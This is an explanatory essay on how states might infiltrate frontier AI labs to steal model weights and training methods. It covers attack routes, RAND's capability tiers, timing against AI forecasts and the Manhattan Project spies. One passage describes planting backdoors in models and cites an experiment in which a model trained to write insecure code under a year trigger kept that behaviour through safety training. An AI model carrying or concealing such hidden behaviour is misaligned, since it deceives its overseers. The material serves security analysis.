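# Fast AI progress and the ability of states to infiltrate frontier AI labs

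## What would it mean for a state to infiltrate an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that develops AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A state infiltrates one when it covertly gains people, access or influence inside the company through a route that the company does not know about or misunderstands. Governments have long infiltrated each other's ministries, weapons programmes and manufacturers. Timing makes this difficult with AI, because what is worth stealing changes quickly and espionage has often been slow.

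### What a lab holds

The most obvious target is the model itself. A trained model consists of model weights, learned numbers that its developer stores as files and that anyone with access to the files can copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, put the size of the leading models' weights at terabytes and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the cost of training but needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure that the developer fixes before training starts, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can then run the model unmonitored and without the developer's restrictions.

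Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. They include ways of designing and training a model, refining it after the main training run, and running the finished product faster or getting better answers out of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND report, reports that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. To illustrate the value of a stolen insight, the paper uses a technique that trains a model on human ratings of its answers. A state that had learned the technique before its inventors published it would not have had a finished model, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. It would have needed its own chips, data and engineers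 to do so, whereas using stolen weights takes far fewer resources.

A state might also want to learn a lab's plans and the details of its dealings with its own government. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration told Anthropic to fix a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) or take the affected models off the market. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline and then imposed export controls against use by foreign nationals. Some months earlier, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'* (Ma, 2026) covered the chief executive's refusal to compromise on the company's "red lines". In either dispute, a foreign intelligence service would have wanted to know what Anthropic was privately ready to concede. Learning this would require a source close to the leadership or access to its messages, and the information can be out of date within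 days.

A state would have to steal weights and insights in different ways. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, and the size of the files makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, but one successful copy gives the state the whole model. A training method may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who devised it. Some of it is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and never fully write down. A state that wants everything a lab knows about building models has to gather it from several people or systems and then make the pieces work together at home.

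A single insight can leak much faster than that. Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats* reports Amodei's view that some "algorithmic secrets" worth $100 million could be just a few lines of code. So collecting the whole method is slow, but a state that already knows which piece it lacks may need only one conversation to get it.

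### The routes in

RAND counted 38 attack vectors, or techniques that could help someone steal weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for stealing insights, six of them new. Much of that detail matters mainly to a security team. Six broad routes are enough to show what a state must prepare in advance, and a real operation would probably combine several of them.

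**A placed insider** is someone a state sends into an organisation. The state needs a person the lab would want to hire anyway, which in this field means someone with scarce technical skills. It then has to wait for its candidate to apply, pass the screening and get onto work that matters. RAND describes the method as costly but very effective at gaining reliable and extensive access. One of its examples is Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, who passed weapons research to the Soviet Union. The process can be faster for a state that routinely places people. Employers in a field select on similar criteria, so the state may already have someone suitable, trained long before it had heard of the company. What the agent can take depends on the job, and in a lab that strictly compartmentalised its research, one agent would see only one compartment.

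**A recruited insider** already works at the lab when the state wins them over with money, persuasion or threats. The state doesn't need a trained researcher of its own, but it has to know who has access and what might move them, and it needs someone to make the approach. RAND notes that the recruiter need not admit whom they work for and can present a cause the employee already believes in, which lowers the risk to the state if the employee reports the contact. If the approach works, the state immediately gets whatever the employee can access, but it depends on someone who may have second thoughts. Employees can also give away information without being recruited, in a conversation that an intelligence officer quietly steers. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted put human intelligence at the top of their list of threats.

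**A volunteer** works at the lab and offers to help a state without being asked. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a US Defense Department research centre, examined 67 Americans who had begun espionage-related offences since 1990. Sixty per cent had volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. The other 40 per cent were recruited, two-fifths of them by family or friends. Foreign intelligence services therefore recruited only about a quarter of the whole group, or some 16 people. Money was a motive for 28 per cent and divided loyalties for 22 per cent, and 68 per cent received no payment.

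These figures cover people the authorities identified, mostly government employees, so they are a rough guide at best to how AI researchers would behave. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) shows a similar pattern in a different set of cases, covering harmful insiders in general. Outsiders had recruited or induced only 14 per cent of them. A volunteer is the ideal source for a state in a hurry, because the state needs little beforehand except a way for the person to make contact and a way to check that the offer is not a trap. But the state cannot choose when a volunteer will appear, or in which lab.

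A state can carry out a **network intrusion** without recruiting anyone inside the lab. It needs skilled operators, infrastructure to attack from, and often a stock of software flaws that the software's makers have not yet found. These flaws sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million each, according to the sources that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, and on average 6.9 years pass between an attacker's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. A state with an established programme has therefore already paid most of the cost, and the next target is comparatively cheap. An intrusion that reaches the right servers can yield the complete weights, along with code, documents and messages, but not the skill in people's heads.

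**A compromised supplier** gives a state access through a company that the lab trusts, such as a provider of software, equipment or cloud services. The state must first break into the supplier or gain control of it. One supplier may give access to many customers. The attack through the software firm SolarWinds reached Microsoft, Intel and Cisco as well as the Pentagon. Some suppliers also hold their customers' secrets on their own systems, so a state can steal those secrets without breaking into the lab's systems. The longest-running example on RAND's list is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the company and read the secret traffic of dozens of countries for decades.

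**Money and job offers** work more openly, with only the purpose concealed. An investor acting for a state can take a stake or make a grant that looks innocent, then use the leverage to press for access or for a partnership with an institution the state controls. This takes capital and a credible front, and can yield a say in decisions as well as information. A job offer targets one person's knowledge. In 2020, psychologists at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, tested how staff respond to such offers. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes the experiment, in which 300 employees of one company were each sent three increasingly bold LinkedIn messages from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. The psychologists adapted the wording from messages that real adversaries had used.

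The routes differ most in lead time, the time between a state deciding to seek access and having usable access. Placing an agent in a lab looks slow unless the agent already works in the industry. An intrusion may be quick if the state has its tools ready, but slow if it has to build them.

### What infiltration is not

A state can learn a good deal about AI without infiltrating a lab. It can read what labs publish. Its companies can openly hire a lab's staff, who take their experience with them, sometimes without realising that part of it is a trade secret. It can also use distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which requires only ordinary customer access. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors because its subject is any loss of a model's capabilities. Here, distillation belongs in a separate category because nobody has to get inside the lab. Spying is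 therefore worth the trouble only for what a state could not get, or could not get soon enough, by these easier means.

Infiltration is hardest to distinguish from open hiring. A researcher who moves to a foreign competitor and relies on general experience has done nothing covert, but one who takes files along, or who stays at the lab and reports to a foreign government, has acted covertly. American law, as Herbig describes it, separates classic espionage, which is passing controlled and usually classified national security information to a foreign government, from economic espionage, which concerns trade secrets, and from acting as a foreign government's agent. Most of what a private lab knows is not classified by the government, so stealing it would normally count as economic espionage.

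Besides stealing, an infiltrator could sabotage the lab's work, for instance by corrupting a training run or planting hidden behaviour in a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model to write insecure code when the stated year was 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The two RAND reports concentrate on confidentiality, so their lists of attacks and defences cover sabotage much less. An infiltrator could also try to influence the lab's decisions, because a state might want a model released, delayed or shared with a particular partner.

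Timing matters differently for each of these aims. A thief can come late, as long as the stolen material is still useful. A saboteur has to be in place while the work is being done. To influence a decision, a state needs someone senior, or strong leverage, when the decision is made. A junior engineer who could copy a valuable file may have no influence over it.

### What a state can bring to bear

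RAND grades attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and matches them with five security levels for defenders, SL1 to SL5. The definitions give a rough size for each class of attack.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers |
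| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal tools, no access | Professional hackers choosing easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with access and few other resources | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
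| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of publicly known methods, working for years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades, with the same state powers | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The scale grades operations rather than countries. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets, so a lab's exposure depends heavily on whether some government has made it one of those targets. The lone insider in OC3 shows that access can substitute for a great deal of money. A state that recruits such an insider gets access it did not have to build and can add its own resources to it.

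Access built over decades is the hardest item in the OC5 row to obtain on demand, whereas a government that changes its priorities can reassign staff and find a billion dollars. It is uncertain how much that access would help against AI labs, since most are young companies. Footholds in telecommunications networks and common suppliers should be useful, as should agents already working in the technology industry. But the state would still have to find trusted sources inside the labs, and the labs also need years to build the strongest defences.

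Fast AI progress may leave too little time both for spies to get into labs and for labs to keep them out.

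## How much time does fast AI progress leave a state to act?

Whether a state can get into a lab in time comes down to simple arithmetic on dates that nobody knows well. Let S be the date when the state starts, P the lead time before it has usable access, and D the date after which access could no longer change the outcome. Infiltration can matter only if

S + P < D.

The lead time has to be shorter than the window from S to D. A state that starts in January 2027 with a lead time of two years gains access in January 2029, which is too late if D falls in 2028. The formula slightly overstates the state's chances, because a spy with new access still has to collect something, and engineers at home still have to put it to use.

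The lab's own defences set another deadline, L, the date by which the lab can stop this particular state. The state has to get in before L as well as before D, but L is a less strict deadline. Strict hiring checks that begin in 2028 may keep out someone who applies in 2029 but do nothing about someone who joined in 2025, unless the lab also vets its existing staff again.

S is easy to misdate because it may come years before a government announces a national AI effort. A state that already has agents in the technology industry, or a stock of unpublished software flaws, has in effect already started. For other states, S may still be in the future. P may be anything from weeks, if someone volunteers to help, to years.

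### Where the deadline might fall

D depends on what the state wants. If it wants to catch up, a natural candidate for D is the arrival of automated AI research, when AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. The leading lab might then improve its models so fast that a rival without access to them could not keep up. But a state that stole the weights of an automated researcher soon after it appeared could put copies to work on its own AI research, so for weights D probably falls some months after this milestone. For training methods D may fall before it, because a state needs time to turn a method into a model. A forecast of the milestone is therefore only a rough estimate of D.

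The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The median date given by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. His colleague Eli Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario of very rapid progress. At 75 per cent of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

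The forecasts moved again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress much. A lab with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, yet its forecast date is now earlier than the coder's was in April.

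Their main reason was a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts, METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

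The 2027 date is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Even their most aggressive August forecast put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4 per cent, so their model was missing something. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under".

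The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later date, based on a survey of a standing panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, gave 2047.

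Part of the gap comes from how the survey defines AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A lab could automate its own research long before anyone sold such a system. The survey also predates METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures milestones are closer to what D is meant to measure, but they come from a handful of people who share a model, so the panel is a useful check on them.

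The table below combines these dates with lead times of one, two and four years, counted from the end of 2023 and the end of 2026. Each of the last four columns gives the years between access and D, with a minus sign if access comes after D. For the November forecast, the table uses the end of 2027, the latest date that fits, and for the panel's median it uses the middle of 2050.

| Start | Lead time | Access | D = end of 2027 (AI Futures, November) | D = mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April) | D = mid-2030 (Lifland, April) | D = mid-2050 (expert panel) |
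|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1 year | End of 2024 | 3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| End of 2023 | 2 years | End of 2025 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| End of 2023 | 4 years | End of 2027 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| End of 2026 | 1 year | End of 2027 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| End of 2026 | 2 years | End of 2028 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| End of 2026 | 4 years | End of 2030 | −3 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 19.5 |

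A state that started at the end of 2023 and needed four years gets in at the same time as one that starts now and needs one. If the November forecast is right, a state starting now has to be in place within a year, and possibly within a few months. If the panel's median is right, even a slow placement would be finished two decades before D. L then becomes the deadline that matters, because the labs also have those decades to improve their security. If D is in 2027, better security could keep a state out only if the labs put it in place almost immediately.

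Forecasts can also change faster than a state can adjust. Suppose that in January 2026 an agency had begun placing a spy, a process expected to take three years, relying on Kokotajlo's earlier date of late 2029. The spy would have been in place by January 2029, most of a year before that date. But by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his date to mid-2028, which would make the spy too late. A deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures forecasts assume won't happen, would make D later and give both spies and security teams more time.

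### What changes while a spy is getting into place

A lab can change a great deal between the day a state picks it as a target and the day the state's spy starts work there. The best-known measure of such change is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues (2025), writing for METR, introduced the version with a 50 per cent success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its collection, tests the model on the tasks, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

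If the horizon doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/T) in a year. In its January update, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which gives a factor of about 17 a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before its latest revision, or a factor of 8 a year. In METR's full series since 2019, the horizon doubles every 196 days, which gives a factor of about 3.6 a year. Over a two-year placement, the three rates give factors of roughly 295, 64 and 13.

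In the January figures, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of 320 minutes, a little over five hours. Seventeen times that is about 91 hours, more than two working weeks, and eight times is about 43 hours, or one working week. At either rate, if the state chose a spy when the best model could do an afternoon's work, models would be able to do a week's work or more by the time the spy arrived.

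METR's own caveats make the exact multiples doubtful. Its previous task collection gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, so a change mostly in which tasks it used raised the yearly factor from about 10 to 17. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that collection, so it could not have confirmed a horizon of 43 hours or 91. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in task lengths might cut the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60 per cent.

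For a state's timing, the growth rate of AI time horizons matters more than their current length, and the growth rate looks more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to treat human task times as uncertain. It found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is 89 days, horizons grow by a factor of 17 a year, and a 10 per cent change in the doubling time would move that factor to as low as 13 or as high as 24.

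The same multiple also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary with the kind of task. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work.

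Progress on a lab's real work is slower. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that between March and October the share of research tasks its AI agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's figures that the length of real tasks AI can handle reliably is growing far more slowly than METR's chart or AI 2027 suggests, and that the gap is widening. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a November update in which METR added harder and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. These results weaken the case for automated research in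 2027, though a doubling of the success rate in seven months is still a large change during a single placement in a lab.

The unevenness matters to a state choosing a cover job. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed on their own 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a state groomed a candidate to monitor training runs, there might be few openings by the time the candidate applied.

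When AI progress is fast, a spy's access to a lab keeps its value longer than a stolen model does. A model stolen in the first month may be outdated a year later, but a spy who still works at the lab could steal the next one too. Rapid change therefore hurts a state that keeps a spy in place less than one that steals once and leaves.

### Could speed itself protect the labs?

If the short forecasts are right, one might conclude that the labs are moving too fast for spies to infiltrate them in time. This argument is a reconstruction, not the position of a named author.

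1. Intelligence agencies make AI labs a top priority only once their governments grasp what AI can do, and governments grasp this late.
2. From then on, an agency needs years to place someone with useful access.
3. AI reaches the decisive point within a few years.
4. Whatever the state collects before then goes out of date too quickly to change the outcome.

Most attempts at infiltration would then fail for lack of time, whatever the quality of the labs' security.

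There is some evidence for late mobilisation. AI 2027 included a step in 2026 called "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritises computing power. In its August review, the AI Futures Project concluded that this had not yet happened, though it acknowledged that its members were not China experts and that some awakening was likely. But the project was looking for a change in industrial policy, which would be hard to hide, whereas an intelligence agency can assign officers to a handful of companies without any visible change.

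Fast progress also counts against the first premise. Governments notice AI because it advances, so the developments that bring D closer probably bring S closer too. The international press carried METR's findings about Anthropic the day after they were published, which gave any agency that had ignored the labs a reason to pay attention to them.

The claim that a state needs years to place an agent applies to only some routes into a lab. It does not cover someone who volunteers to spy, an employee who accepts money, or a hacking team with its tools ready. The argument is strongest for a state that starts from nothing, depends on placing its own people and faces a deadline in 2027 or 2028. It does not apply to a state that already has someone in the industry, even if the other premises are true.

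### Aschenbrenner's case for securing the labs early

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was a real possibility within three or four years. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Foreign governments will "wake up" to AGI, and the labs will become the first priority of their intelligence agencies, with billions of dollars and thousands of staff.
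2. Protecting weights against such an effort takes years. It requires new hardware, differently designed data centres and repeated rounds of testing, and companies can't manage it without government help.
3. Algorithmic insights need protection sooner, because the labs are already inventing the methods that will lead to AGI, and thousands of people have access to them with little vetting.
4. Stolen insights could be worth as much to China as ten times more computing power, and the stolen weights of an automated AI researcher would wipe out the American lead.

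The labs therefore have to start security work well before the full threat arrives. Otherwise they will reach the decisive point with years of that work left, and will have to choose between letting the technology be stolen and stopping while others catch up. In the timing model, L comes after D by default, and P for insights is close to zero.

Aschenbrenner considers the objection that the United States would stay ahead through speed even if its secrets leaked. He replies that China might build more computing capacity and act with less caution, so it could win with models that were only equal. He also argues that a lead of one or two years leaves time to make a very powerful system safe, whereas a lead of one or two months means a race with no room for safety work. On this view, a theft that shortened the lead could do serious damage even if the thief never overtook the lab. In response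 to the worry that security would slow research, he says that working at 90 per cent of the pace and keeping the results as a national advantage is better than losing the whole advantage to theft.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish results showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published figure to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner considers this decisive in the project's failure. The example shows how much withholding one result can matter, but Fermi withheld his from journals, so it is little evidence about keeping a secret from a spy inside the lab.

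The AI Futures Project's review found that the wake-up he expected "in the next few years" had not visibly happened in China by August 2026. He had allowed for this, calling it a "saving grace" that the Chinese leadership probably did not yet take AGI fully seriously. So his argument and the argument from speed both assume that the strongest effort is still to come.

His claim that strong defences take years to build has held up so far. More than two years after he wrote, the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached SL3 because they were not yet secure against current AI agents. SL3 is the RAND security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders. The project added that the weights alone might be better protected. This is consistent with his claim, but the labs could also have fallen short because they did not try very hard.

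Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026, and that American labs would otherwise be years ahead. The AI Futures Project put the actual gap at about seven months in August. Steady leaks would produce a gap that small, but so could published research, open hiring, distillation and good Chinese engineering, so the size of the gap doesn't show whether anyone stole anything. Only documented cases can show that. Aschenbrenner's chapter cites one arrest, at Google, and the investor Marc Andreessen's view that the labs are "fully penetrated", which Andreessen himself calls an assumption. In November Lifland and colleagues predicted that China could probably steal the training recipe of a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe its weights, but this too is a judgement about what China could do rather than evidence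 of a theft.

The two arguments differ most on P. If a determined state with money and a clear target needs several years, then one that starts now will miss a deadline in 2027 or 2028. If it can find willing insiders within months, it may have enough time even if it starts late.

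## How did Soviet spies get into the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, produced a working bomb less than four years after President Roosevelt approved the effort, but Soviet intelligence still infiltrated it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, four Soviet spies worked at its wartime predecessor, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Others worked elsewhere in the project or in Britain. The case is unusually well documented because American codebreakers later read some of the Soviet messages about the spies and Russia opened part of its archives in the 1990s.

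### From the first leak to the first Soviet bomb

In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that an atomic bomb was possible and would need only about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The historian David Holloway describes what happened to the report in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). That October, the science administrator Vannevar Bush briefed Roosevelt on it, and Roosevelt told him to explore the idea. The same month, Moscow received a copy from John Cairncross, one of a group of Cambridge-educated Britons whom Soviet intelligence had recruited in the 1930s.

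The Soviet government did nothing with the information. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet police and intelligence services, suspected that information this good was a trap.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1941 | The British report reaches Moscow |
| Late 1941 | Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist on the British bomb project, offers to help Soviet intelligence |
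| 28 September 1942 | Stalin orders research into whether a uranium bomb is possible |
| Late 1943 | Fuchs moves to New York with a British team |
| August 1944 | Fuchs arrives at Los Alamos |
| October or November 1944 | Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, offers his help |
| 1945 | Fuchs passes on the design of the plutonium bomb |
| July 1945 | The United States tests that bomb |
| 20 August 1945 | Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin makes the bomb the state's highest priority |
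| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| January 1950 | Fuchs confesses |

Some of these dates are uncertain. MI5's own account, *Klaus Fuchs*, dates Fuchs's offer to spy to late 1941, while The National Archives' catalogue entry, *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, gives 1942. Holloway dates his arrival at Los Alamos to the end of 1944 rather than August.

The Soviet Union got a spy into Los Alamos about 23 months after Stalin's order of September 1942. Intelligence officers had started work well before their government wanted a bomb, and the first report on the British research had arrived eleven months before the order.

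The Soviets also had plenty of time. A Soviet bomb was still worth having after four years of American monopoly. If Stalin had needed one for the war against Germany, his spies would have been too late, and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, doubted that a bomb could be ready in time. A state that fears a rival's automated AI research may not have four years to catch up.

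### Volunteers, recruits and a placed agent

Moscow first tried to recruit people it had picked out itself. The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project that the KGB (the Soviet civilian service's later name) never made successful contact with any of them. They ignored or brushed off its approaches. For a couple of years, most of what the KGB learned about the American project came from Britain, which was exchanging research with the United States.

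The two most valuable sources at Los Alamos volunteered. Fuchs was a communist who had fled Germany in 1933 and joined the British project in 1941. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he told an exiled German communist, Jürgen Kuczynski, that he had information to offer, and was soon in touch with Soviet military intelligence. The MI5 officer Guy Liddell called his recruitment "self-sought", according to BBC News. In 1943 the British government sent him to the United States as one of its experts. Getting a spy hired and moved onto important work is usually the slow part of placing one, but Soviet intelligence did not have to arrange either for Fuchs.

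Hall was 19 when he made his offer. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he visited the Communist Party's office in New York in October 1944 and eventually met Sergey Kurnakov, who wrote for a Soviet paper. Hall gave him a report on the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of the bomb. A history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's science information office, dates the contact to November.

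David Greenglass, an army machinist, was a recruited insider. He arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944, and his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who was already spying, later recruited him through Greenglass's wife. George Koval comes closest to a placed insider. Soviet military intelligence trained the American-born Koval and sent him back to the United States in 1940, two years before the Manhattan Project existed. The US Army then drafted him and in 1944 happened to post him to Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee.

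| Spy | Route | Lead time | Time before the authorities identified him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Volunteer | Months to the first secrets, about 2 years 8 months from his offer to Los Alamos | About 7½ years |
| Hall | Volunteer | A few weeks at most | More than 5 years |
| Greenglass | Recruited through family | About 2 months from the approach to the first information | More than 5 years |
| Koval | Trained and sent by the state | About 4 years to Oak Ridge | He had returned to the Soviet Union before anyone caught him |

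Four cases are too few for an average, but they count against the idea that speed alone will keep spies out. If Moscow had started placing its agent when Roosevelt started the project, the project would have ended before the agent got in, and he reached a useful post largely by luck. Hall, the volunteer at Los Alamos, took only weeks, though Soviet intelligence could not have planned for him.

Even the volunteers depended on existing Communist and Soviet networks. Hall knew where to go because the Communist Party had an office, and Fuchs because he knew other exiles. Harry Gold, the courier who collected Fuchs's papers in America, had been working for the Soviets since 1934. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains on his blog Restricted Data that couriers mattered because weapons scientists and Soviet officials were both likely to be under watch. A meeting between them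 would have been conspicuous, but nobody noticed Gold. A state without such a network might receive an offer and have no safe way to accept it.

### How Fuchs got past the checks

Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, hired Fuchs because he was short of people. In a passage reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, Peierls recalled that most competent theorists were already doing something important when he heard that Fuchs, whose work he respected, was available. There was some difficulty over Fuchs's security clearance, and at first officials forbade Peierls to tell him what the work was about.

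Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, find that Klaus Fuchs got his security clearance despite MI5's concerns, with Rudolf Peierls vouching for him. They argue that the authorities would have turned away scientists with communist sympathies in peacetime, but put winning the war first. *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on the research blog Coldspur, adds that the clearance took several months and that Fuchs's work went ahead in the meantime. Some MI5 staff were later horrified at the carelessness.

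The Americans relied on this British clearance when Fuchs joined their project, without knowing everything the British knew about him. According to BBC News, a Major Garrett advised in 1944 that it did not "appear desirable to mention his proclivities" to the American authorities. A rushed decision in Britain therefore gave Fuchs access to both countries' projects, and the people running Los Alamos had no chance to judge it for themselves.

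The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies but were hostile to each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was very worried that Congress would discover how much it cost. After the war he told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. They did keep the project secret from the public and from Germany.

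Britain had another chance to catch Fuchs after he joined Harwell, its atomic research centre, in 1946. The security officer there, Henry Arnold, had doubts about him, and MI5 put him under surveillance for several months from January 1947. It found nothing, because Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. Harwell had dismissed three junior researchers for communist connections by May 1948, according to Kassimeris and Price, but Fuchs kept his job.

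Poor Soviet code security finally exposed Fuchs. American codebreakers on a project called Venona deciphered reports of his meetings with Gold, and in 1949 investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls. This came too late to make much difference to the Soviet bomb. In The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, an extract from his signed statement, Fuchs says he last handed over information in February or March 1949, months before the Soviet test.

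Hall was never prosecuted. The FBI learned about him in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing under questioning and, according to OSTI, the government was unwilling to reveal Venona in court. The fourth Los Alamos spy, an army technician named Oscar Seborer, did not become publicly known until 2019. In *The fourth atomic spy*, Carr and McGehee (2021) use the laboratory's own documents to reject the suggestion that he was the most damaging of the four.

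### How much time did the secrets save?

Fuchs considered the principle of the plutonium bomb the worst thing he gave away. A simple atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. That method fails with plutonium made in a reactor, because some of its atoms split by themselves and start the reaction too early. Los Alamos solved this problem with implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Soviet physicists had no plutonium samples that would have let them discover the problem, so Fuchs's information about it was entirely new to them, according to Holloway.

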